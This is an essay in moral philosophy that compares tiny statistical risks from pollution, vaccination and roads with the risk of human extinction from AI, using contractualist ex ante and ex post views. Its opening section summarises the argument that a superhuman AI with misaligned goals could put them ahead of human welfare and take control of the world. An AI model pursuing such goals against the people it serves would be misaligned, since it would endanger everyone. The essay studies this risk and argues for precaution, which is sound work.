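# Air Pollution, Vaccination and Speed Limits Compared with the Risk of Human Extinction from AI

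## Tiny risks to many people and one risk to everyone

Many ordinary activities give each person a very small chance of dying, but so many people face that chance that somebody will almost certainly die. Governments know this when they license a power station, recommend a vaccine or set a speed limit. Because the numbers are large, they can often predict roughly how many people will die, but not who. These are called statistical deaths. Most people accept at least some of these activities. Some researchers now believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, which raises the questions of whether that risk resembles the ones people already live with and whether the comparison is a reason for precaution. Precaution here means slowing, limiting or forgoing an activity because of its risk, even though this delays or loses some of its benefits.

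Of the everyday cases, dirty air kills by far the most people. State of Global Air (2025), a worldwide assessment of the health effects of pollution, attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about 90 percent of them in low- and middle-income countries. That is roughly one death a year for every thousand people alive, so the combined risk is not tiny. Only high blood pressure accounts for more early deaths. But any one factory or power station usually adds only a tiny amount to any one person's risk, and a doctor can rarely say which patient with heart disease would have survived if the air had been cleaner.

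Unlike pollution from a factory upwind, a vaccine endangers the same people it is meant to protect. It protects most recipients and, very rarely, seriously harms one. If a vaccine kills one recipient in a million, a country that gives it to sixty million people should expect about sixty deaths, while the disease might otherwise kill many thousands.

Fast roads shorten journeys but make crashes deadlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* illustrates the moral problem using the example of Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits from cars every day because he drives to work and buys goods delivered to shops by road. One morning, a car kills him while he is walking his dog. The driver was sober, within the speed limit and not at fault. Everyone who supports letting people drive knows that accidents like this will sometimes happen when millions of people drive every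 day.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, outlines the usual argument that advanced AI is dangerous. Machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world are possible and may be built soon, though he treats the timing as the most debatable part. Unless the developers make sure that such a machine's goals match human values, it may form quite different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Estimates of the danger vary, but many are far from tiny. In a 2023 survey that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

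### Complaints, and whether to add them up

The simplest way to judge a risky policy is to add up everything it does to everyone. Utilitarians do this with well-being and consider a policy right if its total gains exceed its total losses. Adding up different people's gains or losses in this way, so that many small ones can outweigh one large one, is called aggregation. The main rival method in the debate about risk comes from contractualism, a theory due mainly to the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon and his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists hold that an act is permissible only if it can be justified to each person it affects individually. A person's complaint against a policy is their reason to reject it because of what it does to them. To compare policies, contractualists find the strongest complaint that any one person has against each policy, then prefer the policy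 whose strongest complaint is weakest. Different people's complaints cannot be added together, because no one person suffers the combined loss.

In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is lying with electrical equipment on his arm. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks, though his injury will not get worse with time. Rescuing him means switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match, which has an hour left and a great many viewers. With enough viewers, their combined annoyance would outweigh an hour of Jones's pain, and a utilitarian would then leave him there until the match ended. Scanlon thinks that is plainly wrong, because each viewer has only a small complaint, and no number of small complaints can outweigh Jones's very large one. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism,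 Complaints, and Risk*, draws the general rule that trivial complaints should never add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, joked that the Jones example fails as an appeal to commonly held convictions. One reader replied with a more serious worry that rescuing Jones saves him from harm, while the viewers merely miss out on a pleasure, so this difference, rather than the numbers, may explain the verdict. A variant in Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, avoids this problem. One can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. Both choices prevent harm, and most people would still save Ann.

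Refusing to aggregate also creates a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes six swimmers trapped by the tide, five on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard who can reach only one rock in time. Nearly everyone thinks the lifeguard should save the five. But each swimmer has the same complaint against being left, and if complaints cannot be added together, it is hard to see why the lifeguard should not just toss a coin. Some contractualists accept the coin toss. Others let numbers break a tie between equally serious complaints, so the lifeguard should save the five, but the football viewers' smaller complaints still cannot outweigh Jones's.

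None of these people faces a mere chance of harm, whereas in the everyday cases almost everybody does. Before the accident, Bob had a very small chance of being killed by a car and was nearly certain to benefit from other people's driving. The accident killed him, so he would have done better in a city without cars. On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a small chance of death gives a small complaint. On the ex post view, it depends on what will happen to whoever is harmed, even if nobody yet knows who that is. If driving is going to kill somebody, that person has a complaint against death at full or nearly full strength.

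The ex ante and ex post views disagree about an example by the philosopher Johann Frick, which Rüger sets out. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of getting no protection. The ex ante view favours the second vaccine, because each child's complaint against it is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, which makes it weaker than the complaint against a paralysed leg. The ex post view favours the first vaccine. Under the second, about a thousand children would die, at least one almost certainly would, and that child's complaint outweighs any complaint about a leg. Scanlon took the ex post side in 1998 and later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

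### Eight billion people and one chance in a million

Suppose that each of the world's eight billion people faces a one-in-a-million chance of death from some activity. Write n for the number of people and p for each person's chance of dying. The expected deaths are n multiplied by p:

np = 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

This figure is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Whether 8,000 people will die depends on how one person's fate is connected with another's, which the sum leaves out.

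In one version the risks are independent: one person's death tells us nothing about whether another will die. It is as if everybody drew from a separate urn holding a million balls, one of them black. The chance that a given person survives is 1 − p, the chance that all survive is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and so the chance of at least one death is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With these numbers, the chance that nobody dies, written as a decimal, has more than three thousand zeros before the first nonzero digit. The death toll will almost certainly be within about 300 of 8,000. A government that approves the activity cannot know who will die, but it knows fairly precisely how many people will.

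If a single ball decides for everyone, the risk is completely correlated, so people live or die together. Everybody dies with probability one in a million, and otherwise nobody does, so the chance of at least one death is also one in a million. Each person's chance of dying is the same as before, and so is the expected number of deaths, which is 8,000 in a population of eight billion. But the actual number of deaths will be either zero or eight billion. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* makes the same point with a hundred million people who each have a 0.005 percent risk of a fatal disease. If the risks are independent, a treatment that removes them can be expected to save about 5,000 lives. If they are fully dependent, it will save either a hundred million people or, much more probably, nobody.

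If n people each face a probability p of death, the expected number of deaths is np, however the risks are correlated. The chance of at least one death, however, can be anywhere from p to np, or to 1 if np is greater than 1. Steuwer gives cases across this range in which forty million Californians each face a one-in-forty-million chance of death, so one death is expected. If a giant roulette wheel picks one victim, someone is certain to die. If each person faces a separate gun that fires independently of the others, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one death and a 26 percent chance of at least two. If the risk is that a gas turns poisonous and kills the whole state, the chance of any death is one in forty million. Independent risks are therefore not certain to kill someone just because many people face them. For small p, the chance of at least one death is about 1 − e^(−np), which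 approaches certainty only when the expected number of deaths is well above one.

Regulators commonly value a reduction in risk only by the expected deaths it avoids. They price each of those deaths at the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk. If people will on average pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, a million such payments remove one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Removing that risk for all eight billion people would then be worth $80 billion, whether each person faces it separately or a single event would kill everyone. Philosophers disagree about whether equal expected deaths call for equal treatment, and Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that contractualists cannot always treat them equally.

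### Size and correlation

The risk of extinction from AI is close to the single ball. Curran writes that "AI goes rogue, or it does not", and she says the same of asteroids and supervolcanoes. This is a simplification, because an AI disaster might kill many people and leave others alive. The everyday risks are not perfectly independent either, since a bad batch of vaccine or a week of smog can kill a number of people together, though no road accident kills a whole country.

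The other difference is the size of each person's risk. A 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure within the range that many researchers give, is a 10 percent chance of death for every person alive, a hundred thousand times the one in a million of the example. Size and correlation can vary separately:

| Each person's risk | How the risks are connected | Expected deaths | Chance that someone dies | Chance that everyone dies |
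|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Independent | 8,000 | Practically certain | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | Fully correlated | 8,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | Independent | 800 million | Practically certain | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10 | Fully correlated | 800 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

The everyday cases mostly belong near the top row and AI, on common estimates, in the bottom one. The two steps between them are easy to confuse. Suppose someone argues that a mere chance of disaster is no reason to hold back AI, because cars kill people every year and nobody wants to ban them. One reply is that AI could kill everybody at once. Another is that no driver would accept a one-in-ten chance of dying. If better evidence lowered the estimate for AI to one in a million, only the reply about everybody dying at once would hold. If AI instead threatened to kill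 a random tenth of humanity, only the reply about drivers would hold.

Häggström's own analogy has both features. An impatient taxi driver at a bridge that has begun to lift asks a passenger travelling with two family members whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But a passenger travelling alone would refuse too, so the size of the risk is reason enough, and the example doesn't show how much the prospect of the family dying together adds.

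Distinguishing the two also helps with a doubt about the arithmetic. Häggström multiplies eight billion by one in a million for an imaginary release of an AI model and gets the same 8,000 expected deaths. He would give that number very serious weight, but he is not prepared to forbid the release on that basis alone, because decision theorists have never agreed on whether multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is sound. This doubt is reasonable for the second row of the table. It does not apply to the first row, where the 8,000 deaths are almost certain, and it barely applies to the last, because one in ten is not a tiny probability.

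### Gains, agreement and what can be done afterwards

The comparison also depends on three features that n and p don't capture. One is who benefits. A policy passes the own-benefit test if each person who faces its risk can expect to gain more from the policy than they lose from the risk. A vaccine may easily pass for the child who receives it, while a smelter may fail for a family living downwind, even if the two risks are equally small. For AI, the result depends on the size of the risk, how large the benefits would be and who would get them.

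Another difference is who agreed to the risk. Häggström points out that his taxi driver at least asks the passengers, while the heads of AI companies have asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. He thinks democratic consent is missing, from voters who know about the risk and have had a chance to vote on it. He does not conclude that each person should have a veto, because that would stop nearly every large project, including roads.

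The last difference is what can be done afterwards. Money can't help Bob once he is dead, but the city can support his family, and it can lower the speed limit if too many people die as he did. A health agency can withdraw a vaccine that turns out to be more dangerous than the trials suggested. Human extinction would leave no families to support and no agency to change the rules, so any correction has to be made before the disaster, which requires warning signs to appear and somebody to act on them.

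## Judging a risk by each person's prospects

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for the ex ante view using the choice between two vaccines described earlier. One would save all one million children but paralyse one of each child's legs. The unreliable one would leave each child with a 0.1 percent chance of dying, independent of the other children's outcomes.

### A million separate gambles

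Frick's argument starts with a single child, whom Rüger calls Ann. Rüger gives a life in full health 10 points, death 0, and life with a paralysed leg 8. The paralysing vaccine is worth 8 points to Ann for certain. The unreliable one is worth

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Someone who cared only about Ann would therefore choose the unreliable vaccine. The exact score for the paralysed leg hardly matters, since the paralysing vaccine would be better for her only if that score were above 9.99. The calculation assumes that death and paralysis belong on a single scale, and people may disagree about how to construct one.

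The other 999,999 children face the same odds, so the unreliable vaccine is the better choice for each of them too. Frick treats the policy as a million separate gambles, each in the interest of the child who takes it. About a thousand children will die, but the government can tell every family, including the families of those who die, that it did what was best for their child when it had to choose. It could not say that to any family if it had used the paralysing vaccine.

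This rests on the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any other option does. A person's expected well-being is the average of their possible levels of well-being, weighted by how likely each one is. The principle never requires weighing one child's gain against another's loss, because each comparison is between two prospects for the same child.

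Frick also considers a vaccine that would fully protect 999,000 children but do nothing for the other thousand because of their genes. Doctors can list those thousand by name in advance. About as many children would die as with the unreliable vaccine, but the ex ante view ranks this vaccine below even the paralysing one, because nobody could tell a child on the list that it was a good gamble for her. The ex post view treats it as about equal to the unreliable vaccine, and Frick considers this a serious flaw in that view. Rüger objects that the ex ante view would accept this vaccine if doctors lost the list, although the same children would die.

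### If people could look ahead

The philosopher Aaron James defends the ex ante view. He argues that if people may object to a policy because of how it actually turns out for them, most public policy becomes hard to justify, and contractualism conflicts with common sense, much as utilitarianism does.

Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, explains the difficulty by imagining that people could see their own fate under a policy before accepting it. Hardly anyone would agree to a new bridge if they knew it would kill them, just so that other people could avoid traffic jams. Almost any useful large-scale activity will kill somebody, so someone could reject virtually every rule that permits one.

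This argument works best against policies that mainly provide convenience. A vaccine may kill sixty people, but people would also die without it, so a contractualist who lets numbers break ties between equally serious complaints can still approve it. The same reasoning cannot justify a faster road if its only benefit is shorter journeys.

Fried does not think the ex ante view saves contractualism either. If benefits and dangers are spread fairly evenly and people know little about how they differ from the average, each person will prefer roughly the policy with the best average result, which is also the one with the greatest total. The contractualist then agrees with the utilitarian, though for different reasons. James partly agrees with Fried. He thinks contractualism rules out only certain kinds of aggregation, and that another kind is unavoidable and entirely proper in public life.

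With extinction, the theories can agree exactly. If n people all faced the same risk and received the same benefits from AI, the total change in their expected well-being would be n times the change for one person, so the total could be positive only if each person's prospects improved. The theories could still disagree because most utilitarians would also count the loss of future generations.

### How everyday risks pass

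For somebody who expects to live another forty years, a one-in-a-million chance of losing those years means an average loss of about 21 minutes of life. If a policy imposes that risk on them but is worth more to them than 21 minutes of life, they have no complaint on the ex ante view. For most people who use roads or buy goods delivered by lorry, the benefits are easily worth one such risk.

The ex ante view does not excuse every tiny risk, because people who gain nothing from a risk have a complaint against it, though another individual may have a stronger one. Suppose fast roads give a man who never benefits from them a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. A very low speed limit would remove that risk, but it would also slow ambulances and raise a woman with a heart condition's chance of dying by one in a hundred. Her complaint against the limit is ten thousand times as strong as his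 complaint against the risk. But if the only people who benefited from fast roads were drivers who each saved two minutes, his complaint would be the strongest, and a strict contractualist would have to side with him however many drivers there were.

The ex ante view can also give too much weight to one person in great danger. In another of Frick's cases, a miner is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer, cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent for each of a hundred other workers. That would save two lives on average. But the ex ante view favours the rescue, because each of those workers would gain only two percentage points in their chance of survival, while the trapped miner would gain his life.

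If there were a thousand other workers, the safety work would save twenty lives on average. Frick thinks that at some such number it would be right to let the trapped miner die, because he counts the much greater loss of life as a separate reason, outside contractualism. Rüger replies that defenders of the ex post view could appeal to the same reason whenever their theory gave an unwelcome answer. He also doubts that contractualism is worth much as a theory if its defenders must often appeal to reasons outside it.

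The same conflict arises in public health, where saving more people can mean neglecting those most at risk. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that the ex ante view fits common intuitions in many of these cases, but doubts that it can fit all of them. He concludes that the view identifies considerations any ethics of risk must include, even if it isn't a complete ethics of risk.

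### A large risk for everyone

If AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, the person with forty years left loses four years of life on average instead of 21 minutes. On Rüger's scale, a healthy child loses 0.01 points from a one-in-a-thousand chance of death and a full point from a one-in-ten chance, which is half the loss from a permanently paralysed leg. Nearly everyone alive would have a complaint of roughly this size before counting any benefits.

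Frick's cases are about vaccines and mines, and he does not make this argument about AI himself. It is inferred from his premise that a complaint shrinks in proportion to the chance of harm, combined with the estimate, shared by many AI researchers, that the chance of extinction is at least several percent. If both are right, discounting for probability makes complaints about everyday risks very weak but does little to weaken the complaint about AI. Häggström also concludes that the risk from AI is unacceptable, but he argues from the size of the risk, the lack of democratic consent and the weakness of current safety tests, not from contractualism.

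A large complaint against an option does not always rule it out. The unreliable vaccine would still be the better choice for Ann if it failed one child in ten, because 9 points is better than 8, and it would stay better until it failed one in five. But Ann will die without a vaccine, and the only other one available paralyses her leg, whereas most people can expect an ordinary life without advanced AI. For the person with forty years left, the benefits of AI would have to be worth more than four years of life to justify a 10 percent risk. Faster office work would not be worth that much, but cures for the main diseases of old age might be, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that people alive today could gain enough to justify a substantial risk.

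The healthy person's complaint could also be outweighed by that of a patient who will die within a year unless AI produces a cure, and who has an even chance of getting one in time if development goes ahead at full speed. If the cure would give her forty more years, full-speed development is worth about eighteen years to her, even after allowing for a 10 percent risk of extinction. That is more than four times the healthy person's expected loss. A strict ex ante contractualist would have to side with the patient against eight billion people, just as they would side with the trapped miner. Anyone who finds this absurd can follow Frick and give separate weight to the greater loss of life, here 800 million expected deaths, but the case for precaution then no longer rests on individual complaints alone.

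The argument also depends on the risk being large. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the ex ante view would treat it like an ordinary road risk, because each person's prospects are the same whether people die separately or all together.

Companies release AI models one after another, so it matters whether the risk being judged is that of one release or of the whole series. Häggström supposes that a 2 percent risk is acceptable for a single release and points out that the same limit would presumably apply to the next model and to other companies' models. After a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive; if every release carried exactly 2 percent, this would happen at the thirty-fifth. Frick's splitting of a vaccination programme into one gamble per child leaves each child's risk the same, but splitting AI development into one gamble per release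 makes everybody's risk look smaller than it is.

### How much one decision changes

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* starts from the ex ante view and reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. It compares giving to a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bednets, with funding work that would make human extinction very slightly less likely. Rethink Priorities bases the strength of a person's claim mainly on how much the donation would improve that person's prospects. A donor can be highly confident that a donation to the very poor would help them a great deal. Reducing extinction risk would improve everyone's chance of survival, but only by a tiny amount, so each person's claim is tiny, and these claims can't be added together. Future people have even weaker claims, because any particular one of them is so unlikely to exist. Rethink Priorities therefore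 concludes that the donor should put the very poor first.

Both conclusions can be right, because the strength of a person's claim depends on how much a decision changes their chances, and a donor can usually change them far less than a government can. If a donation lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9.9999999 percent, each person gains a one-in-a-billion chance of being saved and so has a very weak claim. If an international agreement lowers the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, each person gains an 8 percent chance and has a strong claim, even compared with people at risk of malaria.

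AI companies are harder to judge by their effect on each person's prospects. If ten companies each add one percentage point to the risk of extinction, any one of them can argue that its own share is small. If a rival would quickly take its place, the company can also argue that stopping would hardly change anyone's chances of survival.

Scanlon's version of contractualism suggests an answer, though applying it here is again an inference. He asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a general principle that permits the act. A principle that permits one company to add a percentage point to the risk also permits the other nine to do so, and people can object to the resulting 10 percent risk. Rethink Priorities leaves out principles for simplicity and compares people's claims directly. That simplification makes little difference for a single donor, but it matters when several companies create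 a danger together. Scanlon's test supports a rule that binds all ten companies more strongly than it supports a demand that one of them stop alone.

### Cautious people and bold ones

The calculations so far assume that people care only about the average result. Many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, and it's not obvious that they are unreasonable. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects on these grounds to the ex ante approach as contractualists usually present it. If the approach sets a limit on acceptable risk, people more cautious than the limit assumes could reasonably reject it.

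Scharding draws on the kind of preferences that the philosopher Lara Buchak has studied, in which people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. Suppose that a fairly cautious person squares the chance of survival before using it. A 90 percent chance then counts as 81 percent, so a 10 percent chance of death counts as 19 percent. Someone with a dread of rare disasters might instead give death a weight equal to the square root of its probability. These formulas are only illustrations, but they show how much attitudes can matter to a person with forty years left:

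| Chance of death | Average loss | Cost to a fairly cautious person | Cost to a person who dreads rare disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 21 minutes | 42 minutes | About two weeks |
| 1 in 10 | 4 years | 7.6 years | 12.6 years |

For the fairly cautious person, the loss roughly doubles in both rows. That will seldom change anyone's mind about a road when the loss is 21 minutes, but it easily could when the loss is four years. If AI offered everyone benefits worth five years of life, a person who went by the average would accept the 10 percent risk and a fairly cautious person would refuse it. For people like these, differences in attitude to risk matter much more at one in ten than at one in a million.

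Everyday risks are also hard to justify to people who dread rare disasters. Their weighting makes a one-in-a-million risk count a thousand times as much, so a policy that imposes one must give each of them a benefit worth two weeks of life, and few single policies do. If their attitude is reasonable, they can reject many things that governments now allow. The ex ante defence of ordinary risks must therefore limit which attitudes to risk count.

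Scharding proposes basing the limit on the population's risk preferences. This would stop one very fearful person from vetoing every road, but it would still expose unusually cautious people to more risk than they would choose. Some of them can drive less or decline a voluntary vaccine, although avoiding dirty air is harder. But nobody can lower the risk of human extinction for themselves alone, so everyone faces whatever level of risk the most powerful governments and companies accept.

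People disagree about that level. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose view Häggström discusses, would accept a risk of extinction from AI of up to 2 percent. He argues that AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. Häggström puts his limit far below the present risk, which he estimates at well over 10 percent, but does not give a figure. Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as how dangerous a world without advanced AI would be, but two people who agreed on all the facts could still set different limits.

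*Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (Cibinel, 2022) examines how to choose on behalf of people with different attitudes to risk. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl had argued that anyone making such choices sometimes faces a dilemma in which, for every option, there is another that everyone prefers or that is sure to turn out better.

A policy that everyone prefers can be certain to turn out worse. In a simple example, Carol hates risk and Dan enjoys it. Under the first policy, a coin toss gives Carol either 21 extra years of life or 1, while Dan gets 11 for certain. Under the second, Carol gets 10 for certain, while the coin toss gives Dan either 20 or 0. Both may prefer the second policy, because it gives each of them the kind of prospect they like. But if the coin lands heads, the two people gain 21 and 11 years under the first policy and 20 and 10 under the second. If it lands tails,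 they gain 11 and 1 under the first and 10 and 0 under the second. Leaving aside who gets which gain, the second policy turns out worse either way. Cibinel offers an account based on individual complaints and argues that it escapes the dilemma.

The example works only because the policies give Carol and Dan different prospects. If AI either killed everyone or benefited everyone equally, a policy that was certain to turn out worse would be certain to turn out worse for each person, and no sensible attitude to risk would favour it. Blessenohl's dilemma could arise again if the benefits went mainly to some people. Otherwise, the only difficulty would be that some people would take the gamble and others would not.

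When people disagree about whether to take a risk, comparing their complaints can sometimes settle the disagreement, if each complaint is measured by that person's own attitude to risk. If the benefits of AI are worth five years and the risk is 10 percent, a fairly cautious person is 2.6 years worse off if AI goes ahead, while a bolder person, who goes by the average, is one year worse off if it does not. The cautious person therefore has the stronger complaint. If the benefits were worth seven years, the complaints would be 0.6 years and three years, and the bolder person's would be stronger. A delay usually costs the bolder person less than giving up AI for good, since most of the benefits would still arrive later. Slowing down is therefore easier to justify to bolder people than a permanent ban, except to those who are likely to die before the delay ends.

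## Judging a risk by the deaths it will cause

The ex ante view has a problem when one person is in mortal danger and many others each face a small risk. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a lottery that will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers at random and kill them. You can save those 800, whoever they turn out to be, or you can save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being killed, and so has only a tiny complaint if you save Ted. Ted's complaint against being left to die is ten thousand times as strong. If complaints can't be added together, the view requires you to save Ted and let the 800 die.

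Philosophers call Ted an identified victim because we know who he is before we act. The 800 are statistical victims, because the draw that picks them hasn't happened yet. If it had, and we knew their names, each of the 800 would have a complaint as strong as Ted's, and a contractualist who lets numbers break ties would save them. So the ex ante verdict depends on whether the draw comes before or after the decision, although 800 lives are at stake either way. Francis extends the case to a quintillion people in Andromeda, a trillion of whom, chosen at random, will die. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of death, so the ex ante view seems to imply that we should save Ted's left hand rather than a trillion lives.

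Frick accepts that the larger number should take priority here because of the effect on people's well-being, the same separate reason he gives in the case of the thousand mineworkers. Francis replies that this reason needs limits. If well-being adds up, preventing enough headaches would matter more than saving a life, which is the conclusion contractualists set out to avoid. Frick therefore needs a rule that adds up deaths against deaths but doesn't add up headaches against deaths. Francis argues that anyone with such a rule could decide these cases without the ex ante complaints.

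That goes slightly too far, because Frick also thinks we should rescue the trapped miner when safety work would save only two lives on average, and a rule that counted lives would not explain why. But people who don't share his judgement about the miner have little reason to measure complaints by prospects if they also need a separate rule for large numbers.

Ted's case doesn't raise this difficulty on the ex post view. If the lottery goes ahead, eight hundred people will die. Each of them has a full complaint against death, and so does Ted. Since these complaints are equally strong, the side with more of them prevails.

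### A victim without a name

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses a smaller case by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. One of them is certain to hit it. You are the only person who can work the mine detector, but you are weak and the weather is bad, so going out would give you pneumonia. The injury from the mine would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1 percent chance of suffering it, which gives an ex ante complaint of

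0.01 × 10 = 0.1

where your complaint against pneumonia is 1. On the ex ante view you may stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau objects that you know from the start that somebody will be badly hurt. All you lack is a name, and she thinks that not knowing a person's name is no reason to care less about their injury.

Rüger gives a harsher example, in which a villain has locked twenty-six hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and twenty-five of heavy glass. He makes you choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the heavy boxes, whose glass will stop the bullets but crack and permanently disfigure the other twenty-five. On the scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, then on both views you should save her, because nobody else stands to lose more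 than half a point.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that any of the hostages might be in the ordinary one. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage can expect 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62 points. If he shoots at the others, each can expect only about 9.52. On the ex ante view, you should now let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box, even though one person is still in there and will die to spare twenty-five others a lesser injury. The same view implies that you should save that person if there are twenty hostages but not if there are more than twenty-one, although extra hostages make nobody's injury worse. Rüger thinks this is the kind of aggregation contractualism was meant to rule out.

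Defenders of the ex ante view can accept the result, because none of the hostages knows which box they are in and all of them would choose the better odds if asked. Frick also directs the charge of aggregation at the ex post view. Each child who takes a risky vaccine has a weak complaint, he argues, and the ex post view makes a strong one by combining the fates of different children in different possible futures. The philosopher Michael Otsuka answers that whoever dies will be a real person. Rüger makes a similar point by contrasting risks of death with headaches. Nobody suffers the sum of a thousand people's headaches, but if a thousand people each run a small risk of death and one dies, that person suffers the whole loss.

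Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for a different reason. A rule could let doctors pick a few people at random and perform painful, dangerous experiments on them against their will. If the experiments led to enough cures, the rule would improve everyone's prospects, so the ex ante view would allow it. Frick tries to avoid this result by requiring that every step of a policy be justifiable to each person when it is carried out. Once the doctors have picked their subjects, the next step is to hurt particular people who object, and nobody could justify that to them. This requirement rules out the experiments, but it doesn't help with the opaque boxes, because the villain fires before anyone learns who is inside.

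### Forty million Californians

The ex post view is easiest to apply when somebody is certain to die. Steuwer tests it on cases where a death becomes less and less likely. In each, a comet is about to spread a deadly pathogen and the government has two ways to stop it. With one, a Florida man named Bob Johnson would lose a leg. With the other, each of forty million Californians would face a one-in-forty-million chance of death. In Wheel, Guns and Gas, the danger comes from the roulette wheel, the separate guns and the gas that might kill the whole state, as described earlier. In Dust, the fourth case, a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian who has a particular genetic weakness, though nobody knows who that is. Steuwer devised Gas, and Otsuka devised the other three.

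On the usual ex ante view, we should save Johnson's leg in all four cases, because a one-in-forty-million chance of death is grounds for a far weaker complaint than the loss of a leg. The ex post view implies that we should protect the Californians instead in Dust and Wheel, because someone will otherwise certainly die.

Steuwer would sacrifice Johnson's leg in Dust but not in Wheel. He measures a person's complaint by the real chance they face, whether or not anyone knows who they are. In Dust, the Californian with the genetic weakness is already a particular person whom the dust is certain to kill, and Steuwer calls such victims doomed. In Wheel, every Californian has an excellent chance of living before the wheel spins, and whoever dies is merely luckless.

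Steuwer supports the distinction with a story from the Second World War, though the writer who told it could not vouch for it. Bomber crews at a Pacific base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. The commanders could have doubled that chance by loading some planes with more bombs and too little fuel to return, which would have sent half the crews to certain death and spared the rest. They refused. Steuwer thinks people recoil from the plan because it dooms particular airmen, and would still recoil if nobody knew which planes were doomed.

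Guns raises a new problem for the ex post view because there is a 37 percent chance that nobody will die. One option is to count a full complaint only when a death is certain. Steuwer rejects this using the example of a coin toss that harms one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. Somebody will be harmed unless the coin lands on its edge, and it would be odd if that remote possibility entirely changed the moral verdict.

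A better option is to discount gradually. Imagine lining up all Californians afterwards from worst off to best off, with some rule for breaking ties. Nobody knows in advance who will stand where, but we can calculate the chance that the person in each place will have died. That person's complaint is then a complaint against death, multiplied by this chance:

| Case | Worst-off person | Second worst-off | Third worst-off | Best-off person | Total for all forty million places |
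|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guns | 63% | 26% | 8% | Practically 0 | 1 |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

The person in second place is dead only if at least two people have died, the person in third place only if at least three have, and so on. Adding up the chances in a row therefore always gives the expected number of deaths:

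expected deaths = P(at least 1 death) + P(at least 2 deaths) + P(at least 3 deaths) + …

Steuwer calls this rule for discounting complaints Ex Post Discounting. He thinks defenders of the ex post view should also want a second principle, Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, under which policies with the same expected number of deaths are equally hard to justify. A person's death is just as bad for that person whether or not others die too, so it shouldn't matter whether the deaths would happen together or separately.

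The philosopher Victor Tadros disagrees with the second principle. Suppose one policy will kill exactly one person, while another has a 25 percent chance of killing nobody, a 50 percent chance of killing one person and a 25 percent chance of killing two. Both policies have one expected death, but Tadros prefers the one that might kill nobody. Steuwer replies that this treats the second death as less important than the first, which is hard to justify to the second person killed.

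The two principles agree that Johnson should lose his leg in Wheel, but they conflict in Gas. In Gas, every Californian, including the worst-off, has only a one-in-forty-million chance of having died. Under Ex Post Discounting, no Californian therefore has more than a trivial complaint, and Johnson should keep his leg. Under Equal Treatment, Gas is as bad as Wheel because one death is expected in each, so Johnson should lose his leg.

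The conflict arises because the total of one in the table belongs to a single person in Wheel, but in Gas it is the sum of forty million tiny complaints. Contractualists refused to add up the football viewers' small complaints against Jones, so they need a reason to add up complaints in Gas. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists should give up Equal Treatment and let the Californians run the risk in Gas. Their view then has the fault they find in the ex ante view, since they would save an identified person but not the same number of statistical people, at least when the statistical victims would all die together.

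### People who may not be there

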